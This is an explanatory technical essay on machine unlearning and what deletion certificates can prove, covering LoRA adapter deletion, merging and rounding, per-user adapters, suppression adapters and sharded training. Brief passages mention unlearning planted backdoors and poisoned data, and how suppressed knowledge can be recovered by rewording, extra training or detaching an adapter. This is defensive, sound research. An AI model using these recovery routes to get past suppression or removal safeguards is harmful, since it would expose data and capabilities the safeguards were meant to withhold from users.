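# Certifying machine unlearning: what deleting an adapter proves, and what it leaves in the model

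## Deciding what is to be removed

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data, or what the model learned from that data, no longer affects it. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most of the early work concerned privacy. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but a company that erases a record from its database may still run a model trained on it. Researchers have since used the term much more broadly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) lists toxic language, knowledge useful for making weapons, planted backdoors, the Harry Potter books and artistic styles among the targets of published methods.

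Unlearning methods vary as much as their targets. Some developers delete a detachable part of the model, such as an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen base model and stored separately. Others adjust the weights that all the training data shares, or leave the weights alone and filter the outputs. Developers may call any of these unlearning, so a reader learns little from a certificate that uses the word without specifying what was done. Anyone writing or judging a certificate must first settle which claim it makes.

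### How training spreads a record over the weights

A language model's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often billions of them. During training, software feeds the model a small batch of records, measures how badly the model predicted them, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Each record changes weights that earlier records have already changed and later ones will change again, so no weight can be attributed to a single record by the end.

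Nobody can find a record in a model's weights and delete it like a row in a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, starts from this limitation. (NeurIPS published a shorter version, cited as Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025.) A developer can instead remove the record from the training data and train a new model. If the developer removes the record but keeps the old model, the information stays in the weights, and according to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), an adversary who can only query the model can often recover it.

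Records differ in how much they matter. One measure, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work by Feldman, is the memorisation score of a record *i* in a training set *D*:

mem(*i*) = P(model predicts *i* correctly after training on *D*) − P(model predicts *i* correctly after training on *D* without *i*)

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" gets a high memorisation score, because only a model trained on that photograph would answer "chair". Cross-influence is the same difference measured on another record *j*, and it shows how much training on *i* helps the model with *j*. Together the two quantities predict the effect of a removal. If both are low, removing the record changes almost nothing. If only the memorisation score is high, the model loses that record and little else. If both are high, its predictions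 on other people's records also get worse.

### One adapter, 1,000 customers

Suppose a company freezes a base model's weights and trains one adapter on the support transcripts of 1,000 customers. It serves the base model and the adapter together as a support assistant. One customer then asks the company to delete her data.

Her transcripts are the forget set, the training records whose removal is requested. The transcripts of the other 999 customers are the retain set, which the model may keep using. The company can also build a reference model by training a new adapter on the retain set alone, with the same base model and procedure. The reference model shows how the assistant would behave if she had never been a customer.

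Choosing which records belong in the forget set takes judgement. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's photographs should cover family pictures, or pictures in which the person stands in the background. The company faces the same question over a call her husband made from his own account about her order. Removing every record that contains her details would also remove records that other customers never asked to withdraw, but a narrower forget set would leave some of her details in the training data.

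Her phone number appears only in her transcripts, so the adapter could only have learned it from them. But her transcripts also include the steps for resetting a router, which appear in hundreds of others, so an adapter trained without hers would reproduce those steps just as well.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, used nearly the same arrangement as a test bed. They trained adapters on 1,000 records over a frozen base model, then trained again on only the 800 records in the retain set, leaving out the 200 in the forget set. They note, and this applies to the company too, that retraining the adapter excludes the forget set only from fine-tuning (the company's own added training). The base model may still have been trained on the same records in pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage run by its developer.

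### Exact, approximate and certified unlearning

Exact unlearning produces a model from the same distribution of possible models as retraining on the retain set, which is the training data without the forget set. The definition refers to a distribution because training is partly random, and two runs on identical data can end in different weights if the records are in a different order. Retraining meets this definition trivially, and for the company it means training one new adapter on 999 customers' transcripts. Developers can reduce the retraining if they prepare for deletions before training, for example by training separate sub-models on separate portions of the data so that a deletion requires retraining only one. They cannot add this preparation after the model is trained. Bogen and colleagues avoid the word "exact" because readers may take it to mean that the method can perfectly unlearn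 anything.

Approximate unlearning changes the existing model's weights, using little compute, to approximate a model retrained without the forget set. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, separates methods that aim for similar weights from those that aim only for similar behaviour on inputs related to the forget set. Gradient ascent, a common method, reverses the training update on the forget set to raise the model's error there. Nothing in the method makes it stop when the model matches a retrained one. It can stop too early, or continue until the assistant handles the customer's transcripts worse than a model that never saw them, which is itself evidence that she asked for deletion.

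Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proven bound, written (ε, δ), on how well anyone could distinguish its results from those of retraining. Smaller numbers mean a stronger guarantee. The proof holds only under its assumptions. According to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, most certified algorithms require a convex loss, which is roughly an error surface shaped like a single bowl. Large neural networks do not have such a surface. Bogen and colleagues add that nearly all of these methods come from older kinds of machine learning that sort inputs into fixed categories. They also note that a method may still work reasonably well outside its assumptions, but the guarantee no longer applies.

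### Certificates and audits

"Certified" in that sense describes an algorithm, whereas a certificate is a document. The fullest attempt to say what a certificate should contain is *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022), a review by researchers at NatWest Group and University College London. The review defines a certificate of unlearning as a set of verifiable claims from which outsiders can recompute and analyse the guarantee. The claims should show that, for any training set and any subset removed from it, the updated model holds sufficiently little information about that subset. How little is sufficient depends on the guarantee, which might be a proof of exactness or a bound in ε.

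Mercuri and colleagues define an unlearning algorithm as an update procedure paired with its certificate, so a procedure without a certificate does not qualify. They also hold that test results alone are not enough, since the data is often sensitive, and that auditors should receive enough material, such as source code, to repeat past removals themselves. They call the definition a straw man and leave it to others to judge how much proof is required.

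The customer wants to know about one removal from one model, so a general theorem about all datasets would interest her only as support. For her purposes, a certificate is a signed statement that a specified removal was made, with evidence that others can check. *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (2026), which concerns deleting entries from a separate memory store, gives a good example of how to state such claims. For each claim, its table lists the state against which to check the deletion and what the claim does not cover. The exclusions include deletion from the model's weights.

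An audit gathers evidence for or against such a statement. It may compare the model with a retrained one, as Gulati and Wunder do, or test a mathematical claim directly. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* does the latter. If a test can tell the updated model from a retrained one more reliably than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false. If it cannot, the claim has passed one test but is still unproved. Xue and colleagues report that a model can pass one verification criterion and fail another, and they warn that providers may choose which outcomes to show. The company should therefore settle on its claim before it runs any test.

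### Four claims

"We have deleted your data from the model" could describe any of the following.

- Module removal: the company takes a named part out of the model that it serves. It deletes the adapter and runs the base model alone.
- Influence removal: the model becomes what it would have been, exactly or nearly, had a stated training stage not used the forget set. The company trains a new adapter on the other 999 customers' transcripts.
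- Knowledge removal: nobody can recover a stated fact or capability from the model by stated means, whichever data the model learned it from. The company shows that neither a fixed set of prompts nor further training brings out the customer's phone number.
- Suppression: the model stops showing knowledge that its weights still hold. The company blocks any answer that contains the number.

It is tempting to read the list as a chain in which each claim secures the one after it. None of them does.

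Deleting an adapter undoes only the company's own fine-tuning. If the customer once posted her complaint, including her phone number, on a public forum that the base model's developer collected for pretraining, the base model may still hold the number. An inspector can confirm that the adapter is gone, but the assistant may still produce the number. The company cannot certify that the base model was trained without her data, because it has no access to the developer's data. Deletion also discards what the adapter learned from 999 customers who made no request, so the remaining model differs from the reference model in that respect too.

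Completely removing the influence of some records can leave the knowledge in the model, because other records also contain it. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a training set of simple shapes, where the forget set is two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognises the circles, because plenty of other circles remain, but fails on the star, because few other stars do. Bogen and colleagues give a case from a working system, the image generator CommonCanvas, which was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data had no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse but did include people's own photographs, from visits to Disney World for example, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable mouse. Removing the influence of unlicensed images could not have prevented this, because the model never trained on them.

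For influence removal, it is not a failure if the assistant can still explain how to reset a router after the customer's transcripts have been removed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", that a correctly updated model should still be able to use information that the retain set contains. A claim of knowledge removal, however, would be false as long as anyone could get the steps out of the assistant.

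Suppose, then, that the knowledge really has gone. The model may still produce the unwanted answer if a user supplies the missing piece. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, work through a toy example with six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped, gallops. A cat has an ear, an eye and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of the tiger perfectly. "Big" and "striped" have to stay, or the model could no longer reason about zebras. A user now writes in the prompt that there is an animal which is a cat, big and striped, and asks about it. The model reasons about tigers as well as it did before. In the paper's notation, where *M* is the original model, *M̂* the model after removal and *X̂* the removed material,

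*M*(*X̂*) ≈ *M̂*(prompt + *X̂*)

Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" and conclude that developers who want to control content will need filters even after exact unlearning. The paper gives examples but no measurements, and its argument is stronger when the user has to supply less of the information. A user who types the customer's phone number into the prompt gets back a number they already had. But if a user describes a bomb under another name and the model returns a recipe because the chemistry was still in the weights, the user has received more than they supplied.

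The argument excludes privacy requests, but Bogen and colleagues show that a version of it applies to them too. If a user types in a person's address and demographic details, which may all be public, the model can combine them with patterns from similar people and reveal something about that person's health. In the company's case, the similar people would be the other 999 customers, whose transcripts the company may keep.

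Suppression is the easiest of the four to mistake for something else, because an assistant that declines to give the number looks convincing. If the company used an output filter, the weights are unchanged, and the company has had to keep the number so that the filter can recognise it. Bogen and colleagues note this tension for privacy requests in particular. Methods that alter the weights can also suppress material without removing it. Yoon and colleagues put several under this heading or near it, among them lowering the probability of certain outputs, scrambling the model's internal response to certain topics, overwriting one answer with another, and training the model to say "I don't know". They cite studies in which a paraphrase, another language or a little extra training brought the supposedly forgotten material back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, places most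 gradient-based methods on the lowest of its three levels, where the defence holds only against outsiders who prompt the model in ordinary ways. The forum post *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* suggests that most methods are weak because they barely change the weights, so the structure behind the capability survives and further training only has to reconnect it.

A model can also fail every question in the forget set and still be influenced by that data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems, and must later remove them. The developer makes the model fail on every question in that collection, but it still solves other hard problems better than it would have without the training. They call this remaining influence a derived capability, and testing only the listed questions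 would not detect it. Making the model refuse everything near the forget set does not bring it closer to the reference model either, because the reference model would have answered some of those questions correctly.

### What to call it

In the two replies of 2026, Yoon and colleagues and Triantafillou and colleagues agree that "machine unlearning" covers different guarantees, but they define it in opposite ways. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term for influence removal and rename the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues would call influence removal "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including everything the model learned about it from records outside the forget set. A reader who knew only one of the papers would misread a certificate that used the other's definition. Yoon and colleagues would also accept the familiar term with a qualifier,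 provided that each qualifier comes with an explicit guarantee and a stated point of comparison. That condition is useful for a certificate because the company can avoid the dispute by stating what it removed, from which training stage, and which reference model it checked against.

### Matching the request to the claim

The reason for a request usually determines which claim must be certified. If the customer objects that she never consented to the use of her transcripts, removing their influence addresses her objection, and Bogen and colleagues observe that suppressing outputs might then be irrelevant. If she fears that strangers will read her phone number, the model's outputs matter as well. Copyright raises similar concerns about both the use of a work in training and outputs that resemble it too closely. No program can decide in general whether an output is too close, since courts judge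 "substantial similarity" case by case.

A dangerous capability often has no identifiable forget set. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, and removing the whole course would take out far too much useful knowledge. A claim of removal therefore has to be about the capability and the means of recovering it. Developers who publish their weights cannot rely on a filter, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without one.

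When the data to be removed is faulty, the main question is whether the developer has found all of it. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and others in which methods that assume full discovery failed catastrophically when only part of the corrupted data was known. Even full discovery does not guarantee success. In experiments described by Yoon and colleagues, the forget sets consisted entirely of poisoned records, yet existing methods often left the planted behaviour in place.

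| Request | Claim it needs | When it needs more | What would not answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy: "delete my data" | Influence removal, for each training stage that used the records | Add suppression, or knowledge removal for a named fact, if disclosure is the worry | A filter alone, when the objection is to the use of the data |
| Copyright: "you trained on my work" | Influence removal for the listed works | Add suppression if the complaint also concerns outputs that resemble the work | Retraining alone, when licensed or incidental images still show the character |
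| Dangerous capability | Knowledge removal, against stated means of recovery | Add filters against users who supply the missing piece in a prompt | Influence removal for a handful of documents |
| Faulty data, all of it found | Influence removal | Test for the behaviour that the faulty records caused | Refusal on the faulty records themselves |
| Faulty data, only partly found | Knowledge removal, aimed at the error or planted behaviour | Search for the remaining records and retrain | Influence removal for the part already found |

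## Deleting an adapter

The company can delete its adapter in seconds. Whether that also removes the customers' influence depends on how it trained and served the adapter. The arithmetic of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the usual kind of adapter, shows why.

### What an adapter adds to a weight matrix

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. One layer might multiply its input by a matrix *W*₀ with 4096 rows and 4096 columns, which holds 16,777,216 weights. LoRA leaves *W*₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, *B* with 4096 rows and 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows and 4096 columns. Their product *BA* has the same shape as *W*₀, so the layer can use the sum:

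*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

The number 16 is the adapter's rank, and it limits the change to combinations of 16 patterns. Each thin matrix holds 65,536 weights, so the two together hold 131,072, or 0.78% of the 16.8 million in *W*₀. For a whole model, *LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical share of 0.1% to 1% in its own set-ups.

The computation needed for training does not fall in the same proportion. LoRA saves memory and reduces the computation for the weight update, but as Liu and colleagues point out, every training step still runs the text forward through the whole base model and the error back through it. A company that has to retrain its adapter must therefore run full passes through the base model on every remaining record.

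While the adapter stays separate, the software computes two results for an input *x* and adds them:

*Wx* = *W*₀*x* + *B*(*Ax*)

The software unloads the adapter by dropping the second term. Neither training nor use changed *W*₀, so the remaining weights are bit-for-bit identical to the original.

If the forget set is everything the adapter trained on, deleting the adapter is exact unlearning for the fine-tuning stage. The reference model would be the base model plus an adapter trained on no records. A LoRA adapter adds zero before training, so that reference model is the base model.

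### When deletion removes a group's influence

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, sets out conditions under which this works for one group of users among several. The author is the founder of the company Zephara AI, and the preprint is mainly about rerunning training without the forget set and keeping a signed record of each removal. Its guarantee G2 covers adapters. Suppose a company trains a separate adapter for each group, or cohort. Deleting a cohort's adapter removes the cohort's "parametric influence", meaning its effect on the weights, if

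- the base model stayed strictly frozen while the adapter trained,
- nobody merged the adapter into the base model, and
- the cohort's data updated nothing except that adapter.

In the proof, the served weights are the base weights plus one term for each adapter, θ = θ₀ + *P*₁ + … + *P*ₘ. If cohort *j*'s data changed only *P*ⱼ, then no served weight depends on that data after *P*ⱼ is set to zero. X reports no experiment in which anyone deletes an adapter. Its experiments test rerunning the training, on a very small version of GPT-2. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the company's evidence that it met the conditions, and an auditor should spend most of the time on that evidence.

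The base model is no longer frozen once a training run updates any weight outside the adapter, which can happen by accident. If a developer adds a new token for a product name, the run may also train the table that turns tokens into numbers, and the table then carries information from the transcripts. An auditor can detect this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. If the hash of the base weights in service matches that of the developer's original release, the base has not changed.

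X extends the condition to the base model's optimiser state, the running averages of past updates that training software uses to set the next ones. If the transcripts had affected those averages, a later round of training could carry that effect into the base weights. An auditor should check the saved training checkpoint for optimiser entries other than those for *A* and *B*.

Merging means adding *BA* to *W*₀ and storing only the sum. Companies do it for speed, because the layer then needs one multiplication instead of several. After merging, the served model has no separate adapter to unload. The company could delete the adapter file and truthfully report the deletion, but the served model would not change.

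The fingerprint of the served weights would no longer match the release. To find out why, an auditor could subtract the original base weights from the served ones. A merged adapter of rank 16 leaves a difference of rank 16, apart from rounding, whereas ordinary training of the full matrix would usually leave a difference of much higher rank. X's deletion algorithm first checks for a merge. If it finds one, it stops and sends the request to the slower method, rerunning the training.

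The hardest condition to check is that the cohort's data updated nothing else. A colleague may also have used the transcripts to train a tool that sorts incoming questions, or pasted one into a help page that another team used to train a different adapter. Deleting the customers' adapter would leave both in place. An adapter that was not trained on any transcripts can also pick up some of their influence if it was trained while the customers' adapter was loaded. Fingerprints are little help here because the company expected those other parts to change.

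The auditor needs a log of every job that read the transcripts and a search for copies. X's procedure begins with such a search, adding near-duplicates and paraphrases found elsewhere in the training data to the forget set. It uses adapter deletion only if everything found lies inside cohort adapters.

X recommends a short round of training on the retain set after the deletion, because removing one adapter may change how the others behave. A company with only one adapter doesn't need this step. For other companies the step is risky, because the algorithm doesn't specify which weights to train. If the company trains the base model, the base will learn from the remaining cohorts' data, so the next cohort's deletion will not be exact.

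### Why subtracting a merged adapter is not enough

Subtracting *BA* from the merged weights may not restore the original weights exactly, because computers store weights at limited precision. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.0078125 between 1 and 2, and only multiples of 0.00390625 between 0.5 and 1.

Take a weight of 1.0 that the adapter changes by 0.003.

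1. Merging gives 1.003. The nearest available values are 1.0 and 1.0078125, so the computer stores 1.0.
2. Unmerging gives 1.0 − 0.003 = 0.997. The nearest available values are 0.99609375 and 1.0, so the computer stores 0.99609375.

The merged weight held no trace of the adapter, but the attempt to remove the adapter introduced one. An adapter change of 0.001 or 0.005 to the same weight would have cancelled correctly, so the pattern of errors across millions of weights depends on the adapter the company meant to remove. It seems unlikely that anyone could recover a phone number from that pattern. Still, a certificate claiming that the company had restored the base model would be false, and checking the model's fingerprint would reveal this.

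X addresses a similar problem, undoing recent training steps, and compares two methods. Subtracting stored differences restores the weights except for rounding errors. An XOR patch, which records the bits that changed and flips them back, restores the weights exactly. According to the preprint, the stored change for one step of a model with 1.3 billion weights takes up about 2.6 GB before compression, as much as a copy of the weights. A company that plans to merge adapters into its base model may as well keep the original and reload it to undo a merge. It can then merge any remaining adapters again from their files.

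### Whether deletion survives compaction

An adapter is harder to delete once it has been merged with others. When many small adapters accumulate, the system in *Unlearning at Scale* periodically compacts several of them into a single low-rank patch to keep responses fast. The base model stays frozen, so checking it for changes would not reveal the merge. The deletion algorithm requires removing the adapter from "any compacted view" but doesn't specify how.

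How the company compacts the adapters affects whether the operator can later remove one cohort. The company can set two rank-16 adapters side by side as one adapter of rank 32. This keeps each cohort's rows and columns together, so the operator can still cut them out, but it saves no space. To save space, the company has to compress the adapters' sum to a lower rank, which mixes the cohorts. An example with 2 × 2 matrices shows what happens if the operator then tries to subtract one of them.

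| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter for cohort 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Adapter for cohort 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Exact sum | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Closest patch of rank 1 | 1.89, 1.17 | 1.17, 0.72 |
| Patch minus cohort 2's adapter | 0.89, 0.17 | 0.17, −0.28 |

If the deletion had removed all of cohort 2's influence, the last row would match cohort 1's adapter. The differences come from compressing both adapters into one patch, so they still depend on cohort 2's data.

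The company can delete cohorts separately only if it keeps the individual adapters, discards the whole patch and builds a new one from the adapters that remain. X's design allows this because it keeps a file for each cohort until the company retires that cohort. An auditor should ask when the company built the patch now in service. If the company built it before the deletion, the patch still includes the deleted cohort.

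### One adapter for 1,000 customers

Suppose the support company meets every condition. It never merged or compacted its adapter, and the base model's fingerprint matches the release. Once the company deletes the adapter, the customer's transcripts no longer influence the model through fine-tuning. The transcripts of the other 999 customers no longer do either, so those customers lose whatever the assistant had learned about the company's products.

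An experiment in *MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the loss. The team used an adapter to teach two small language models a set of facts, half of which were marked for forgetting. As one baseline, they subtracted the adapter's entire weight change and had another language model judge the answers. Llama 3.2-3B failed to give 99.8% of the answers it was meant to forget, but it could give only 0.4% of those it was meant to keep. For Gemma 3-4B, the figures were 82.0% and 25.0%. The subtraction either restores the base model or overshoots it, depending on which weights it starts from, so these figures are an imperfect guide to unloading an adapter. In both cases, Yagnik and colleagues' explanation applies, which is that the same weight change encodes the facts to forget and the facts to keep.

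Their own method is meant to remove only the unwanted facts from the adapter. It first raises the model's error on the forget set while avoiding directions that would harm the retain set. It then zeroes or subtracts the parts of the adapter that respond most strongly to the forget set, and finally trains on the retain set to repair the damage. On Llama 3.2-3B, this produced 77.4% forgetting and 71.6% retention. That is better than subtracting everything, but it would be a poor response to a deletion request, because the model would still produce more than a fifth of the unwanted facts and would fail to produce more than a quarter of the wanted ones.

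To keep serving the other 999 customers, the company has to train a new adapter from scratch on their transcripts, because continuing from the old one would carry over the departing customer's influence. In the meantime it can serve the base model alone or leave the old adapter running, in which case her data stays in use until the switch. The certificate should therefore give the date the new adapter replaced the old one everywhere. The next customer who leaves will require another training run, so the company may prefer to collect deletion requests and retrain at fixed intervals, if the deadlines for answering them allow it.

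### What deletion leaves behind

Even a perfectly executed deletion covers only the adapter in front of the auditor. Several other things can still hold the customers' data.

- **Prior knowledge in the base model.** X limits the guarantee to the "adapter phase" of training, so it does not cover anything the base model learned from the customer's forum post.
- **Copies and backups.** Adapters are small files that people copy easily. Old versions may sit in training checkpoints, nightly backups, the memory of servers that nobody has restarted, or a contractor's laptop. The company has to trace and delete each one, or list the backups in the certificate with their expiry dates.
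- **Models trained on the adapter's outputs.** If the company used the assistant's answers to train a smaller and cheaper assistant, the smaller model learned from the transcripts at second hand. It needs its own removal.
- **Shared routers.** A router decides which adapter should handle a question. If the company trained it on customers' questions, it holds something learned from them, and the company would have to retrain it without the forget set.

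### A separate adapter for each user

The company could avoid retraining for the other 999 customers if each customer had her own adapter. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes such a system, built at Microsoft AI. It has a frozen base model and four shared "expert" adapters for security, code, data and general questions, which the team trained on curated collections rather than users' data. Everything specific to a user sits in one directory, called a proxy, of about 2 to 5 MB, so 1,000 customers would need about 2 to 5 GB.

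A proxy has three parts. The first is a short list of numbers that shifts the choice of expert towards the user's usual subjects. The second is a set of steering vectors, which the software adds to the model's internal signals at three layers to adjust style, such as how formal or technical an answer is. The third is a personal LoRA adapter of rank 4. When the user asks a question, an off-the-shelf classifier assigns a weight to each of the four experts, and the user's numbers adjust those weights. The software then merges the experts and the personal adapter into one temporary adapter, adds the steering vectors and generates the answer.

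To delete a user, the system follows a fixed protocol.

1. It answers a set of generic prompts with the proxy not loaded, and compares the frequencies of the tokens in those answers with a stored baseline from the base model and experts alone.
2. It overwrites the proxy directory with zeros and removes it.
3. It logs the deletion, the result of the comparison and the time.

The comparison uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical, and the unit here is the nat. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, two sets of answers from the same model also differ. Schneider and colleagues measured this noise, written σ, at about 0.15 nats. The check passes if

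KL divergence ≤ max(2σ, 0.15 nats)

With σ near 0.15, the limit is in effect about 0.30 nats.

They tested the check on two models with four invented users. The average divergence was about 0.21 nats on both. Phi-3.5-mini passed in 81.9% of 476 comparisons and Llama-3.1-8B in 89.2% of 490. The check cannot show that anyone deleted a proxy or measure how often deletion fails, because it runs before the deletion and neither set of answers uses a proxy. It can reveal a fault in how the software leaves the proxy out, or a change in a shared component since the team stored the baseline.

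If the software leaves the proxy out, the failures come from random sampling, as Schneider and colleagues conclude. By the same reasoning, a pass is weak evidence. For the same deletion, the pass rates fell to 23.9% and 16.7% when they tightened the limit from two σ to one, and rose to 97.1% and 99.4% when they loosened it to three.

Their argument that no partial leakage occurred is unconvincing. They describe the scores as falling into two separate groups, with passes below 0.30 and failures above, and take the sharp boundary as evidence. But the pass limit is itself about 0.30, so it would divide any set of scores at that point. For Llama, a single normal distribution with the reported mean of 0.213 and standard deviation of 0.070 would put about 89% of scores below 0.30, which matches the observed pass rate without assuming two groups.

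None of this undermines the design. Schneider and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check and base their guarantee on the structure of the system, in which user information exists only in the proxy. An auditor can test that structure more directly. Deletion should not change the fingerprints of the base model and the four experts. With random sampling switched off and the computing set-up fixed, the model without the proxy should reproduce the baseline text word for word. As a control, the auditor could also run the comparison with the proxy loaded to see whether the check fails when the proxy is present.

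The software cleans up temporary merged adapters some time after loading them, so a version containing the user's personal adapter might outlast the directory on disk. A proxy also gathers what the system has learned about a person into one small directory. Schneider and colleagues warn that someone who stole it could load it onto their own copy of an openly available base model, and deleting the original would not prevent this.

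They acknowledge that the evaluation was also easy, because each of the four users worked in a different field. Two security specialists with different habits would be a harder test of whether one user's proxy affects another's answers.

For the support company, the larger drawback is that what one personal adapter learns does not reach the others. If one customer's transcripts reveal how to fix a faulty router, the other 999 customers don't benefit. Schneider and colleagues suggest, as their next step, updating the shared experts from users' interactions, with added noise to limit what any one person contributes. That would recover some of the benefit of sharing, but it would also put a trace of each user into weights that deleting a proxy does not change. The company could then claim only a statistical limit on that trace, rather than complete removal.

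### Adapters that suppress

In all the cases above, the adapter holds the information the company wants to remove. In some unlearning methods, the base model holds the unwanted knowledge instead, and the adapter stops the model from outputting it.

In *LUNE*, Liu and colleagues freeze the base model and train a LoRA adapter on false or contradictory answers. The model learns, for example, to answer Lyon when asked for the capital of France. This training makes the false answer more probable and the true one less probable. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, the model stopped giving the original answer to 89.0% of the targeted questions, and to 80.8% when the questions were reworded. The base model still holds everything it held before, which Liu and colleagues count as an advantage because a developer can return to the original model.

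Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, use a different kind of adapter. They insert a square matrix after part of each of several middle layers. Each matrix starts as the identity matrix, which leaves signals unchanged. They then calculate a change to each matrix that pushes the signals for the forget set away from the original answers. To protect other knowledge, they restrict the change to directions that the retain set hardly uses (an approximate null space).

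In one TOFU test, Phi-1.5B had to forget 1% of the authors. The overlap between its answers about those authors and the original answers fell from 0.95 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the overlap on retained questions barely changed. A model retrained without those authors scored 0.44, so the adapter reduced the overlap more than retraining did. When the forget set grew to 5% of the authors, a statistical test easily distinguished the model's outputs from the retrained model's (*p* = 2.6 × 10⁻⁷).

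The edit is stored entirely in the inserted matrices, so removing them "restores the original block computation", as Wang and colleagues put it. Anyone with the model's files can do this and recover the knowledge without clever prompts or further training. Under the terms used here, both methods are suppression, and a certificate for either should state that the adapter must stay attached.

An auditor can tell the two uses apart by running the forget-set questions with the adapter attached and again with it detached. Detaching it makes the answers less likely if the adapter taught them to the model, and more likely if the adapter was suppressing them. Suppose the base model can produce the customer's phone number because it was trained on her forum post, and the support company has added an adapter to suppress it. If another customer later asks for deletion and an engineer deletes every adapter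 on the server, the log would show a successful removal, but the assistant could give out the first customer's number again.

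## Training knowledge into parts that can be removed

When one customer leaves, the support company has to train a new adapter on the transcripts of the other 999. It could have reduced that work by planning for deletions before training. Developers who do this arrange for chosen data to end up in a part of the model that they can later remove.

Developers can train knowledge into removable parts in two ways. In separate training, the developer trains each part of the system on a different portion of the data, so that no part depends on another portion's records. In joint training, the developer trains a single model on all the data but directs the updates from labelled records into weights reserved for them. Removing a separately trained part can be exact unlearning. Joint training handles unlabelled records better, but the developer has to measure how much knowledge was removed with the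 reserved weights.

### Dividing the customers into shards

SISA (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2021) is an early design for separate training. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains an independent model on each, and combines the models' outputs. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues point out in *Gradient Routing* (2024) that the developer can instead drop that model.

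The support company could do the same with adapters. It would split its 1,000 customers into ten shards of 100 and train ten adapters over the same frozen base model. When a customer leaves, the company trains one new adapter on the other 99 customers in her shard, which is about a tenth of the work of retraining on everyone.

The saving shrinks if the company handles requests in batches. If ten requests are spread randomly across the ten shards, the probability that none of them affects a given shard is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the company will have to retrain six or seven of the ten adapters on average.

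The reference model for this removal is the same ten-adapter system trained without her transcripts, and the company matches it exactly only if those transcripts affected nothing outside her shard. The company should therefore assign customers to shards by something like a customer number. If it grouped them by transcript topic, her transcripts may have affected which shards other customers were placed in. The rule for combining the adapters must not depend on the transcripts either. If her husband's call about her order is in another shard, retraining her shard's adapter will not remove that call's influence.

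A server can have many adapters without being sharded. In LUMoE, a method from *MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026), each adapter holds refusals for one deletion request, and the knowledge stays in the base model.

### FlexOlmo: one expert per data owner

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applied separate training to a language model with 37 billion weights. The method is intended for organisations, such as hospitals, that may want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data, and may later want to withdraw. For similar reasons, earlier work had merged LoRA adapters trained on separate data. FlexOlmo uses much larger parts, called experts. Each layer of the model contains several experts and a router that chooses which ones process each token.

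The team built the model in four steps.

1. They trained a public model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of web text.
2. For each data owner, they copied the public model and added a second expert to every layer. They trained only the new expert on the owner's data, for 50 billion tokens, and kept the public expert and the attention layers frozen.
3. Alongside the expert, they trained one row of numbers for the router. The router compares each token's signal with every row to decide which experts to use.
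4. They placed all the experts side by side and stacked their rows to form the complete router.

The experts can work together because each one trained alongside the same frozen public expert. In a test with four experts, leaving out this coordination lowered the average benchmark score from 46.7 to 38.8.

To withdraw an owner's data, the operator deletes the owner's expert and its row. The other experts and rows never depended on that data, so the remaining model is the one the team would have assembled if the owner had never joined. Shi and colleagues tested this by removing the news expert, which made the model worse at writing news and left it about the same at unrelated tasks. They did not compare it with a retrained model. The removal is exact because of how they trained the parts, and the test measures only how the removal affects performance.

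An optional last step breaks this guarantee. To improve routing, the team can adjust all the router rows together after assembly. The adjustment uses only public text, but a classifier trained on each owner's private data selects the public documents that resemble that data. The news data would therefore affect the rows of the other experts, and deleting the news expert would not undo that. In the full model, the adjustment raised the average score from 51.3 to 52.4. An operator who wants exact withdrawals can skip the adjustment, or keep the original rows and repeat it without the departing owner. Repeating it takes about 5 billion tokens, a tenth of what one expert needs.

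Keeping the data apart also lowers performance somewhat. In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a similar model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with about twice FlexOlmo's computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data, the jointly trained model scored 46.3.

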